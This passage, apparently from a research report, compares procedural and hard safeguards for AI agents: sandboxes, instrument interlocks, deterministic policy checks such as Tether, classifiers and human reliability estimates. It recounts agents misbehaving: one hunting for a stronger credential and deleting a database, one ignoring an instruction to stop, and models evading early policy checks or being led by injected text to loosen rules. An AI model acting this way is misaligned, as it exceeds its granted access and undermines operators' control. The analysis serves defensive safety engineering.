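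Sandboxes also take work to set up. Anthropic rates the effort as minimal for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on a Mac, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently ran one in a sandbox and another seven had stopped doing so. Among these 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were trouble getting network connections to work and having to recreate their tools and logins, with eight mentions each. Seven said that sharing files was hard or slow.

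Prasakis recruited people for this informal survey through professional contacts, a startup community and a university course, and a third of the sample worked in security. This group probably uses sandboxes more than most developers do, so the true share may be lower than 38%. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort, so difficulty was not the main reason people gave.

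Making a sandbox easier to use would not reach people who have never thought of using one, but Anthropic lets their employers require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through central settings. Those settings cannot require a container, because Claude Code also runs without one, so a company that wants every agent in a container has to control what its developers can install.

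## Agents that operate instruments and plant: interlocks outside the agent

A sandbox protects files and networks by keeping the agent away from them. An agent that operates an X-ray instrument needs access to the motors, shutters and detectors, so its operators must instead limit which commands the equipment accepts. Mistakes with hardware can also be harder to undo, since a company can restore a deleted database from a backup but not a detector that a motor has crushed.

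Scientific facilities already let agents run real equipment. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) give recommendations based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), an X-ray facility near Chicago where scientists use the X-rays at separate experimental stations called beamlines.

### Treating the agent as a fallible operator

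Du and colleagues recommend treating the agent as an operator who will sometimes make mistakes, and never as part of the safety system. Prompts can describe limits, but a model may misread them. The devices' firmware or the shared control software should therefore limit how far and how fast motors move, how long an exposure lasts and how often the agent can send commands. The interlocks on shutters and detectors should be there too. Where this is impossible, fixed code in the agent's tools should enforce the limits. A request that exceeds the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware, and a human operator should be able to take over immediately.

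They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent would have read-only access to a named list of channels, each holding one reading or setting, such as a motor's position. Staff would grant write access only to the channels a task needs. The gateway would run separately from the agent, so a change to the agent's code could not widen the agent's access. If no other network route leads to the equipment, the gateway would also stop an agent that looked for another way in, as the PocketOS agent did.

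Two users can cause a collision even when each sends a sensible command. Du and colleagues therefore recommend one lock for each instrument, shared by people, scripts and agents. Only the lock's holder could move anything on the instrument, and the lock would expire safely if the holder's program crashed. These recommendations rest on engineering experience, not on a comparison of accident rates.

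### One motor command, layer by layer

Suppose a scientist asks an agent to move a detector to 250 mm along a rail whose safe range is 0 to 300 mm. The table combines the layers that Du and colleagues recommend with those that Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lightfall*, a control system being tested at the Advanced Light Source in California. A given beamline may not have all of them.

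| Layer | What it would refuse | What it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | A motor that staff have not made available to the agent | The wrong motor, if it is on the list |
| Check on the numbers | 2,500 mm instead of 250 | 205 mm instead of 250 |
| Approval prompt for long moves | Any move the operator rejects | A mistake the operator does not notice |
| Queue or lock | A move during a scan, or while someone else holds the lock | A command sent by a route outside the queue or lock |
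| Gateway | A write to a channel the task does not need | A wrong value on a permitted channel |
| Motor controller | A position beyond 300 mm, or excessive speed | A collision with a tool left on the rail at 200 mm |
| Independent radiation and access protection | A beam while the enclosure is open | Damage to the sample or the data |

The upper layers catch many mistakes with little effort, but they are not enough to protect the equipment. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026), a paper on microscopes, says that its own range checks are not sufficient and calls for hardware interlocks as well, such as switches that stop the stage at the end of its travel. *PUDA* (2026), a system for automated laboratories, lets agents put together experiments but leaves the movements to driver code that people have reviewed.

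Pandolfi and colleagues exclude the agent and its tools from the safety system. The motor controllers and the radiation protection reject an unsafe command whether it comes from an agent, a person or another program. *Lightfall*'s approval prompt for long moves is a procedural control, like the user's answer in Claude Code.

The queue layer can refuse a command without assessing whether it is sensible. At APS, a program called BAIT MCP passes agents' requests to a server that runs scans one at a time. An agent can read a motor's position during a scan because reads run in the background. If it tries to move the motor, the server refuses, whether or not anyone has told the agent to wait, because a move needs the single slot that the scan is using.

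Du and colleagues note two gaps in this protection. The server cannot detect a person moving the motor by hand or another program sending commands directly. BAIT MCP also has no approval step, because its developers expect the agent's software to provide one. If it doesn't, the motor moves without review. The switch at Buncefield had a similar weakness, since it relied on a padlock that the installer did not know was essential.

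### Certifying the limit instead of the AI

Around the start of 2025, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York announced a white paper and described guardrails as a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. A limit enforced outside the AI is one kind of guardrail, and it can make a system easier to certify. If engineers can't show that an AI component will behave acceptably in every situation, they can instead certify a simple limit around it that prevents the harm. For example, a separate limit could keep a drone flown by an AI component out of an exclusion zone.

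Such a limit depends only on the drone's position, the zone's boundary and how quickly the drone can stop. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can decelerate at 4 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the mechanism takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, so braking must be triggered at least 60 metres from the boundary. An assessor can check this calculation and test it in flight without knowing how the AI chose its route. The assessor must also check the source of the position reading, because an error in a receiver shared by the AI and the limit could defeat both.

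The main restriction on interlocks is that engineers must be able to state the limit in advance, as they can with an exclusion zone on a map but not with "anywhere a sensible pilot would avoid".

Frequent interventions also remove the benefit of using AI. Suppose an agent saves half an hour on each run, and each intervention takes up three hours of an engineer's time. One intervention every six runs would cancel the saving. Making the drone turn back 200 metres from the zone would allow for larger errors in its position but would interrupt more legitimate flights. Its operators might then be tempted to disable the limit, as in the German factories.

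### Official guidance for industrial plant

Government agencies have taken a similar view of industrial safety functions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies. It covers programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water treatment works. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because a model may be unreliable or invent plausible but false information.

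The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection to the plant. An agent that receives only a copy of the readings cannot open a valve, although a person may still act on its bad advice. If AI controls equipment, they want a person involved and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators would therefore need to keep practising the manual skills that AI might otherwise replace.

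Human involvement cannot replace an automatic trip, because a pressure trip can close a valve before anyone has read an approval prompt. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

The guidance, which is voluntary, warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. This strengthens the case for certifying a limit instead of the AI, because plant owners have established methods for certifying a conventional trip.

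Some scientific facilities are more cautious than APS. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) recommends treating everything a language model produces as a suggestion that needs human oversight and testing.

### What trials have measured

The most detailed trial involved a machine that makes X-ray mirrors by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a solid target so that they settle on glass. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write recipes for a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, to within 3%. The agent could run recipes but not command individual devices, and the control software applied the same interlocks to it as to human operators.

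The agent's first two mirrors, made from the same recipe, were about 20% off because the machine was depositing carbon 30% faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent's layer times were within half a second of those in an older recipe written by a person, so a person using the same records would probably have made the same mistake. The agent corrected the recipe after it received measurements of the two mirrors. The next mirror was 2.26% off and the one after that 0.79%.

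These results show that an agent can do useful work within fixed limits. They are little evidence of whether the limits would stop a dangerous command, because every mirror recipe finished without an alarm and nobody tried to defeat the protection. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper lists 16 defects in the software and its documentation.

One small episode allows a comparison between an instruction and an engineered refusal. An operator had left the control software in local mode, so it rejected three recipe uploads. The agent had been instructed to stop in that situation. It instead kept checking whether remote mode had returned, but it could not start the machine.

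The trial also showed that an agent could miss an interlock's refusal, because the control software replied as soon as it accepted a request and any later refusal appeared only in the event log. An agent that took the first reply as proof of success could act on a false assumption, so it has to read the machine's state after every command. Even an abort took about 30 seconds to make the machine safe.

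#### Checking code before it runs

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own programs for an experiment that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. A filter first runs each program in a simulation and compares every operation with limits that staff have set for each device. If all the operations pass, the filter issues a single-use authorisation for that exact program. If the program uses a device with no limits on file, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person.

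The researchers tested the filter on 631 realistic calibration programs, and it approved all of them, so it did not needlessly interrupt routine work. But the filter cannot confirm that a program is safe if the program's steps depend on a measurement, because the simulated light detector always reads zero. It rejects such programs when it detects them, which rules out some useful experiments.

Staff prevented the agent from operating the most hazardous equipment. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. Leaving the oven unconnected is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on the filter's settings.

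The filter also shares a weakness with permits to work. It stores approved programs to avoid simulating them again, and an approval stays valid even if staff later tighten the limits, so someone has to remember to cancel it.

#### Accelerators

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, report that an agent cut the preparation time for one representative task on the Advanced Light Source's accelerator about a hundredfold, while keeping to the safety constraints that apply to human operators. The figure comes from a single task and does not measure safety.

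The agent software used there requires human approval before it changes the accelerator's settings (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*). Operators can change the approval settings with a typed command while the software is running, so the approval step is not a hard constraint.

APS uses the same software on its accelerator, which is harder to protect than a beamline. A single control system has a few million channels, with no natural boundary between instruments, and every beamline depends on it. Du and colleagues report that most agent work there is read-only. Agents can write only to listed channels, within a limit for each, and staff currently confine them to well-defined measurements. No mechanism yet resolves conflicts between two agents that try to use the same part of the machine.

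### Harms that pass every check

A valid command can still be a mistake. In one sputtering run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed every step on an empty holder. A sensor and an interlock could prevent that, but no interlock on the machine could have caught the error that left the mirrors 20% off, because the recipe was safe for the equipment and the error was in the laboratory's records.

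An agent can also choose the wrong device. At the Advanced Light Source, a scientist asked *Lightfall*'s agent to build a control panel for moving samples. The agent linked one control to the wrong motor and did not flag any doubt. The scientist noticed the error and corrected it. A travel limit might not have helped, because the wrong motor could have moved within its own permitted range.

Settings that are each within their limits can still cause harm in combination. If three laser channels feed one beam and each is limited to 40 milliwatts, together they can deliver 120 milliwatts to a lens that tolerates only 100. Wang and colleagues leave it to the operator to add a limit on the total. Their filter can enforce such a limit but cannot detect that one is needed.

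Repeating a permitted action can do similar damage. Suppose a sample tolerates 200 seconds of X-rays in total and each exposure may last one second. Unless the control system keeps a running total, it will allow the 201st exposure. Somebody has to reset that total for each new sample, and an agent that could do this itself could exempt itself from the limit.

Researchers working on automated chemistry laboratories are trying to write rules that cover more of these harms. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that checks each experiment against a table of incompatible chemicals and rejects hazardous mixtures. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes monitoring the order and timing of steps throughout a run, including long waits, but the safety of this approach has not yet been validated. Both approaches still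 depend on someone having listed the dangerous mixture or delay beforehand.

Experienced people sometimes recognise dangers that nobody has written down. *Safe-SDL* (2026) gives the example of a chemist who notices the signs of a runaway reaction, in which the reaction's own heat speeds it up and so releases more heat. A temperature trip can switch off the heater, but by then the reaction may be heating itself. The trip therefore has to act early, so it will also stop some harmless experiments.

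When the concern is a bad result rather than an accident, an independent measurement can provide a check that an interlock cannot. In the sputtering trial, people entered all the measurements used to judge the mirrors, and the agent had no permission to change them. Penkov and colleagues had also fixed the 3% threshold before making any mirrors, so neither the agent nor the researchers could adjust the standard to fit the result.

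## Which agent safeguards are procedural and which are hard

Rules written in a prompt are procedural. Limits built into hardware and the decision not to give the agent a dangerous tool are the safeguards most like the padlock on the pump. Most others are engineered controls that become hard constraints only if nobody can loosen them during the task, so a product's settings can matter more than its type. The table uses the same five questions as for PocketOS.

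| Safeguard | Works if the agent ignores its rules? | Can the agent alter or avoid it? | Who can grant an exception? | What it typically misses | How to test it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No | Yes, by not following them | The user, and in practice the agent | Anything the rule does not mention | Count violations over many runs | Procedural |
| Trained refusals and published behavior codes | Only as far as the training holds | Hostile text can get past them | Nobody formally | Requests unlike those in training | Repeat the tests for every version | Closest to procedural |
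| Classifiers | Yes | Sometimes, by disguising an action | Usually the user, by changing mode | Harm that looks authorised | Mix dangerous and harmless actions | Engineered, not hard |
| Human approval | Yes, the action waits | Yes, by describing it misleadingly | The approver, with a keystroke | Prompts that nobody reads | Plant an obviously wrong command | Engineered wait, procedural decision |
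| Deterministic checks on tool calls | Yes | Not if the policy and its inputs are out of reach | Whoever can edit the policy | Harmful use of permitted actions | Proofs, rule tests and attacks | Engineered; hard if the policy is fixed during the task |
| Limited credentials | Yes | Yes, by finding a stronger one | Whoever issues them | Misuse of the powers they carry | Try forbidden requests | Engineered; hard if no stronger one is within reach |
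| Sandboxes | Yes | Through a flaw or a wrong setting | Depends on the settings | Shared folders and tools outside | Try to escape | Engineered; hard if nothing can run outside |
| Network filters | Yes | By misusing an allowed address | Whoever controls the list | Uploads to allowed sites | Try to send data out | Engineered; hard if the list is fixed |
| Hardware limits | Yes | Not through software | Someone at the machine | Harm within the limit | Test from sensor to actuator | Hard, unless there is a bypass |
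| No tool for the action | Yes | By using another tool | Whoever configures the agent | General tools such as a command line | List what the other tools can do | Elimination; hard if no other tool can do it |

### Rules and training

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can write any policy in a prompt, and doing so gives the impression that something enforces the policy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with narrow jobs such as airline customer service. The agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when those rules were stated only in the prompt, even though software could have enforced them.

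Many of these rules would be easy to move out of the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks, and that a simple check was enough for 95% of those. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that calls language models, found 268 requirements in 27 systems that code could have checked but appeared only in a prompt. Most concern the format of the model's answer, not safety. Still, developers left a similar share of requirements to the prompt where the answer fed into a decision (20.5%) as elsewhere (22.1%).

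Training a model to refuse is most like training a worker, which NIOSH counts as an administrative control. A trained refusal is not quite a procedural control as defined here, because the agent does not have to read a rule at the time. It makes a dangerous action less likely but cannot stop one that the model proposes anyway. A published behavior code affects the agent only through training or a prompt.

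Better training can help a lot. In one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. But more capable models are not reliably better at resisting attacks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that attacks on agents built on four models made them misuse their privileges in 79% to 91% of attempts, depending on the agent's design. The more capable models tended to do worse, perhaps because they follow complex instructions better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, with different attacks and newer models, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so neither result describes trained models in general.

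A new version of a model can also be less safe than the last, because further training can weaken earlier safety training. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened even when the new training examples were harmless. An operator who changes models therefore has to test the agent's behavior again, whereas a credential without permission to delete the database blocks every version from using it to do so.

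### Where the settings decide

Classifiers and approval prompts both rely on software that holds an agent's action until the classifier or a person allows it. Neither is a hard constraint, because that judgement can be wrong. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, and human testers missed 86%.

Credentials, sandboxes and network filters don't rely on judgment to block an action, but people can configure them too loosely. PocketOS's agent found a token with permission to delete the database, by default Claude Code lets users approve commands to run outside its sandbox, and Cowork's allowlist included an address that accepted stolen files.

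*Trident* (2026) shows how to let users approve exceptions within limits. An administrator writes a root policy before deployment, for example that the agent may pay at most $5,000 and only to a vendor on file. For each task, a language model writes a narrower policy based on the user's request. The user can approve a call that goes beyond the task's policy but not beyond the root policy, so the software refuses a $6,000 payment even if the user approves it. The root policy is a hard constraint as long as nobody can edit it during the task.

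Leaving out a tool seems to be the simplest safeguard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent that cannot call external services cannot leak data by calling them. Leaving out tools works well for a booking agent with six tools, but less well for a coding agent, which usually has a command line that can do the work of almost any tool its developers left out.

The word "physical" can hide these differences. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes its software as enforcing safety through "physical tool-call interception", but the interception is entirely in software. A reader might wrongly assume that removing it would require going to a machine.

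### Published ways of sorting safeguards

Many published taxonomies sort safeguards by where or when they act. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns them to stages of an agent's work, and *Out of Control* (2025) describes ten layers, from hardware safeguards to oversight by society. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) links each risk to the agent's components, design or capabilities, and grades the matching controls by how essential they are.

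These lists can help a team notice a missing safeguard, but they do not show what each safeguard depends on. Qi and colleagues, for example, group permission gates with sandboxes, although a user may be able to open a permission gate with a click. Ng and colleagues come closer to showing this dependence by separating "structural" mechanisms, such as sandboxes and restricted privileges, which hold whatever the model does, from mechanisms that screen, detect or correct. Yet their screening category includes both fixed lists of allowed tools and fallible classifiers.

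Baracaldo's scheme is the most useful here because it separates how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a mechanism enforces it. "Do not delete this database" is precise, so a prompt is a needlessly weak way to enforce it. "Do not flatter the user" is vague, and no firm method of enforcing it exists. But Baracaldo's "hard" mainly means deterministic, and a fixed rule that the user can switch off halfway through a task is deterministic without being a hard constraint.

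### How a deterministic check works

A deterministic check gives the same answer whenever the action and the recorded history are the same. Before an action takes effect, the software checks it against rules written in a policy language. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes such a system, developed largely at Google DeepMind for agents that use a command line.

The text of a command often does not show its effects, because a command may start a script that does almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the computer's files and records its system calls, while a proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates the record into basic actions such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether saves the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

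Suppose a company lets an agent read a sensitive list of its servers and upload harmless status reports to an outside site. Each file has a label, and one simplified rule controls uploads:

```
when uploading a file to a site:
    if the file's label is Public, allow
    otherwise, deny
```

The agent first uploads `report.txt`, which is labeled Public, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the server list over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, because no rule forbids copying, but it changes the file's label to Sensitive. When the agent issues the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. A filter that read only the command would have treated both uploads alike.

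Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write similar rules in Datalog, a database language. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it, but the same agent can still email a summary of a public document.

#### When no rule applies

The example policy allows any action that no rule covers. Refusing such actions is safer, because a missing rule then blocks legitimate work, which somebody will probably notice, instead of letting harm through. *Trident* allows a call only if the policy provides for it. Palumbo and colleagues' system lets the operator choose the default, and its deny rules always override its allow rules. As with other strict interlocks, people whose work default refusal keeps blocking may look for a way to turn it off.

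#### What the rule misses

The upload rule doesn't stop the agent from reading the server list and typing its contents into a message to the outside site. The rule covers only file uploads, so the default would let the message through. Tether's full policy closes this gap by also labelling the agent's context. Once the agent has read sensitive data, it can no longer send messages to outside sites.

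Other gaps come from the policy language. Tether's basic actions describe a network request by its destination and any file it sends, not by the operation requested. A policy using these actions could have stopped the PocketOS agent from contacting Railway at all, but it could not have distinguished a request to delete a volume from a harmless query to the same address. A restricted token, checked by Railway itself, would have been the better control.

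#### Who writes the rules

Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an older security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Newer systems try to reduce this effort by using a language model. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into fixed checks. *Sapien* (2026) has a model write a policy for each task before the agent starts, then applies it to every call.

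Enforcement is deterministic in both cases, but the policy may still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns of this and recommends testing rules against scenarios written by other people, and deliberately altering the rules to see whether the tests detect the changes.

### What the tests found

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding-agent runs, some of which included an attack, to compare Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode. They tested the auto mode classifier with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

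| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Giving the classifier the policy reduced its false alarms, but it still applied the policy inconsistently, sometimes allowing requests to addresses not on the policy's list. It also missed attacks hidden inside scripts, which Tether caught by running the scripts.

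The perfect score covers only attacks in which Tether can currently model every step, which excludes those that use background programs or database operations. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a burden if attacks are rare. With one attack in every 1,000 runs, Tether would block more than 45 harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

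*Progent* (2025) checks tool calls against rules that people write in advance and rules that a model writes for each task. In an independent test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard attacks on agents protected by Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time on average. On a simulated Slack workspace, Progent reduced the success rate from 58% to 10.8%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, but the paper acknowledges that these attacks may have been weak.

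Some attacks may still succeed because a model can update Progent's rules during the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile text returned by a tool could lead the model to relax those rules. The check would then correctly apply a rule that is too permissive.

Deterministic checks run quickly. According to *NOMOS*, a model that reviewed every important action in simulated airline bookings added 74% to the running time, while a deterministic check took microseconds. Hong and colleagues found that deterministic checks did not reduce the number of tasks agents completed and often increased it. They suggest that a clear refusal prompts the agent to try a permitted method. A refusal could also help an agent find a gap in the rules, as happened when the PocketOS agent's credential failed and it searched for another.

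### Harms that no fixed rule can state

Tether cannot stop an agent from adding malicious code to a file it has permission to edit, because the agent reads and writes only permitted files and the harm lies in what the code means. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a language model to inspect their content, so no fixed rule could handle them.

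Vague requirements cause a similar problem. Software can check the rule "Do not change a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it", but it can't check "Refuse anything unsafe" unless someone defines unsafe. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave no requirements and 24% gave only general goals. The few with checkable requirements all concerned agents with a specific job. Narrowing an agent's job therefore makes it easier to write rules for the agent, and also limits what it can damage.

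Some vague requirements have a part that software can check. No rule can determine whether an agent's report is honest, but the software around the agent can reject the claim "the tests passed" until it has run the tests itself. Ng and colleagues argue for such evidence requirements and found them documented in only two of 12 public agent systems. These requirements resemble Riley and Weyman's proposal to keep a plant shut down until the fitter returns the permit.

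Operators have to rely on training, classifiers and people for risks that hard controls can't prevent. Baracaldo gives the example of a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions, which can put lives at risk. No deterministic method can prevent this, so an operator can reasonably use weaker methods here and still refuse to rely on a prompt to protect a database.

### Do only hard limits count?

Ng and colleagues argue that safety should come from the software around a model, because training cannot guarantee what an agent will do. This argument is strongest where an action is easy to identify and hard to reverse. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town of AI agents. When the software refused criminal actions before they took effect, it stopped 341 attempts and no crimes occurred in 18 runs. When it only punished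 agents afterwards, the main offender's behavior changed little. In one study, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

The result was zero because the software blocked the actions that the study counted as crimes. It does not rule out other harm, such as agents misleading each other. All three researchers helped design the system they tested. A prompt had also led one agent to commit most of the crimes.

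Another of their studies complicates the case for outside limits. They gave one organisation control of the town's rules and had it cheat, and it let through 71 crimes by its own agents. The limit was independent of the model, but the organisation controlling it had an interest in breaking it. When each organisation checked the shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes.

#### Layers of imperfect checks

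Other researchers accept that each safeguard will sometimes fail, so they rely on several. Ng and colleagues also support layering safeguards, saying that an attacker who defeats one layer will face many more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the harm would be minor, and recommends stronger prevention and recovery controls where it would be severe.

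The checks may fail on the same cases, like industrial protections that share a cause of failure. For example, adding Anthropic's testers to its classifier raised the share of commands blocked by only 0.6 percentage points.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering an agent's actions will not usually make it safe if it has broad access to tools. Because detection may be imperfect, *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sensibly suggests that serious prohibitions should, where feasible, have a second form of enforcement that does not depend on how the agent interprets them. Layers of classifiers and reviewers can then deal with lesser harms and those that cannot be defined by a rule.

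#### The systems-engineering critique

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that safety depends on how a whole organisation controls its agents. Ranking individual safeguards can miss hazards that arise when every part works as intended. They applied three methods from other safety-critical industries to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents.

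The first method was to examine who was responsible for what. The documents described access controls, lists of allowed commands, automated tests and sandboxes in some detail, but not who wrote or updated the policies behind them. They named someone who could expand an agent's use, but no one who could reduce it.

The next method was to look for actions that could cause harm because of their timing. For example, a safety team might correctly decide to shut down an agent, but only after the agent had done the damage. The final method was to examine how ordinary work could weaken several safeguards together. The same policies guide the developers, restrict the agent, set the standard for code review and determine when monitors raise an alarm, so gradually relaxing them could weaken all four safeguards.

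The industrial cases support this argument. The tank at Buncefield had an automatic shutdown switch, but nobody had made sure that it still worked after each test. Ranking the switch above a written procedure would have been correct for that type of control in general, but misleading about how well this tank was protected.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data for their critique, and they acknowledge that the missing responsibilities may exist inside real companies. They also did not estimate how likely any of the hazards were. The ranking still helps a team with limited time choose between a prompt and a restricted credential. It misleads when the team treats it as a score for the whole system and does not ask who sets the credential's permissions or who would notice if they changed.

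### Where the industrial comparison fails

The usual reliability calculation for an interlock assumes that hidden faults occur at a steady rate and independently of when someone needs the protection. An AI agent, unlike a pump, may search for a fault and use it. When Sistla and colleagues had a model try to get past early versions of Tether, it succeeded in up to 40% of attempts, and they needed three versions to bring this down to zero. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. A gap like this could cause no trouble for months, but once an agent found it, the control could fail every time. A good record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that the control would withstand an attack.

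In this respect an agent is more like a worker than a pump. The operator at Formosa Plastics also looked for another way to open the valve and found an air hose, but had to walk to the reactor and use equipment within reach, while an agent can try many commands in a few minutes. Carlucci and colleagues note a related weakness in one of their methods, which assumes that people and equipment are doing their best under difficult conditions and not trying to defeat the controls.

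Software limits are also easier to change than physical locks. To remove a padlock, someone has to be at the pump with a key or bolt cutters, but an administrator can remotely loosen the policy for every agent in a company, and so can an attacker who steals the administrator's password. Repairs are faster too. AECL had to ask each hospital to disable a key on the Therac-25's keyboard, whereas a developer can correct a faulty rule once and send the correction to every computer.

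Tether can run a command on a disposable layer of files, examine the result and discard it. An operator cannot test a valve this way, because a leak caused by opening it cannot be undone. Tether's method only works for changes that stay inside the computer. It cannot take back a message that has reached another company, so it has to decide whether to allow the message before it is sent.

The comparison is weakest when an agent writes the code that sets its own limits. A pump does not design its interlock, but a coding agent may edit permission files, write tests or configure the sandbox for its next task. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem, in which agents write so much of a company's code and tests that reviewers end up judging new work against the agents' earlier work. A systematic mistake could then become part of the tests that should catch it.

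Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not apply if the policy lets an agent change the policy itself. Operators therefore need to keep policies, important tests and powerful credentials where the agent cannot write to them, and have someone else approve any changes, just as HSENI says that nobody should issue a permit to themselves. An agent can still help to draft the rules. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to propose Tether's policy and write proofs about it. The proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, but people still have to choose what to prove.

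## When procedural safeguards degrade

Fixed rules cannot specify every harm, so operators of AI agents will keep relying on written instructions and human review to prevent some of them. These safeguards usually become less reliable gradually, when people are short of time, see many requests but few real dangers, have poor information, get used to exceptions, or have little to do but watch a machine.

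### Estimating human error

Safety engineers use human reliability methods to estimate how much unfavourable conditions increase human error. The analyst starts with a basic error rate for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each unfavourable condition present.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and has 38 such factors. Each has a maximum multiplier M, and the analyst judges what proportion *a* of the worst case applies. The applied multiplier is then (M − 1) × *a* + 1. The table gives some of the maximum multipliers from Bell and Williams (2016), *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*.

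| Condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | 17 |
| Shortage of time | 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 |
| Displays or procedures with inconsistent meanings | 3 |
| Time of day (about 3 a.m. compared with 4 p.m.) | 2.4 |
| Boredom | 1.4 |

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of requests under good conditions. Extreme time pressure would raise this rate to 11%. Time pressure at half the worst case would raise it to 6%, because (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. If the reviewer were also distracted, again to half the worst case, the rate would rise by a further factor of 2.5, to 15%.

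Williams, who had devised the method, checked its multipliers with Bell. They went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their standards. They kept 32 of the 38 factors unchanged, some because new studies supported them and others because nothing had contradicted them. They used expert judgement to choose a worst case for each factor, and they consider the ranking of the factors more certain than their exact size.

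SPAR-H, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses eight factors to adjust a basic error rate. That rate is one in 100 for tasks that involve diagnosis and one in 1,000 for simple actions. For an action, the analyst multiplies the rate by 10 if there is barely enough time, and by 0.1 if there is at least five times as much as the task needs. If there is too little time, the analyst treats failure as certain.

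Take a worker who tests the air for flammable gas before a repair. The basic rate for an action is 0.001. Low experience multiplies it by 3 and a poor written procedure by 5, which gives 0.015, or 1.5%. If the worker also has barely enough time, the combined factor is 150. SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable, so that the result cannot exceed 1:

0.001 × 150 / (0.001 × 149 + 1) = 0.13

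The chance of an error is then 13%. With five times as much time as the test needs, it would be 0.15%.

Accident records also implicate time pressure in errors, though less precisely. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, a study of South Korean accidents from 2010 to 2017, lists lack of working time, ignored alarms and poor concentration among the causes of errors in carrying out tasks. Like the other accident records, it cannot show how often hurried work ended safely.

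### A 50.7% error rate for gas tests

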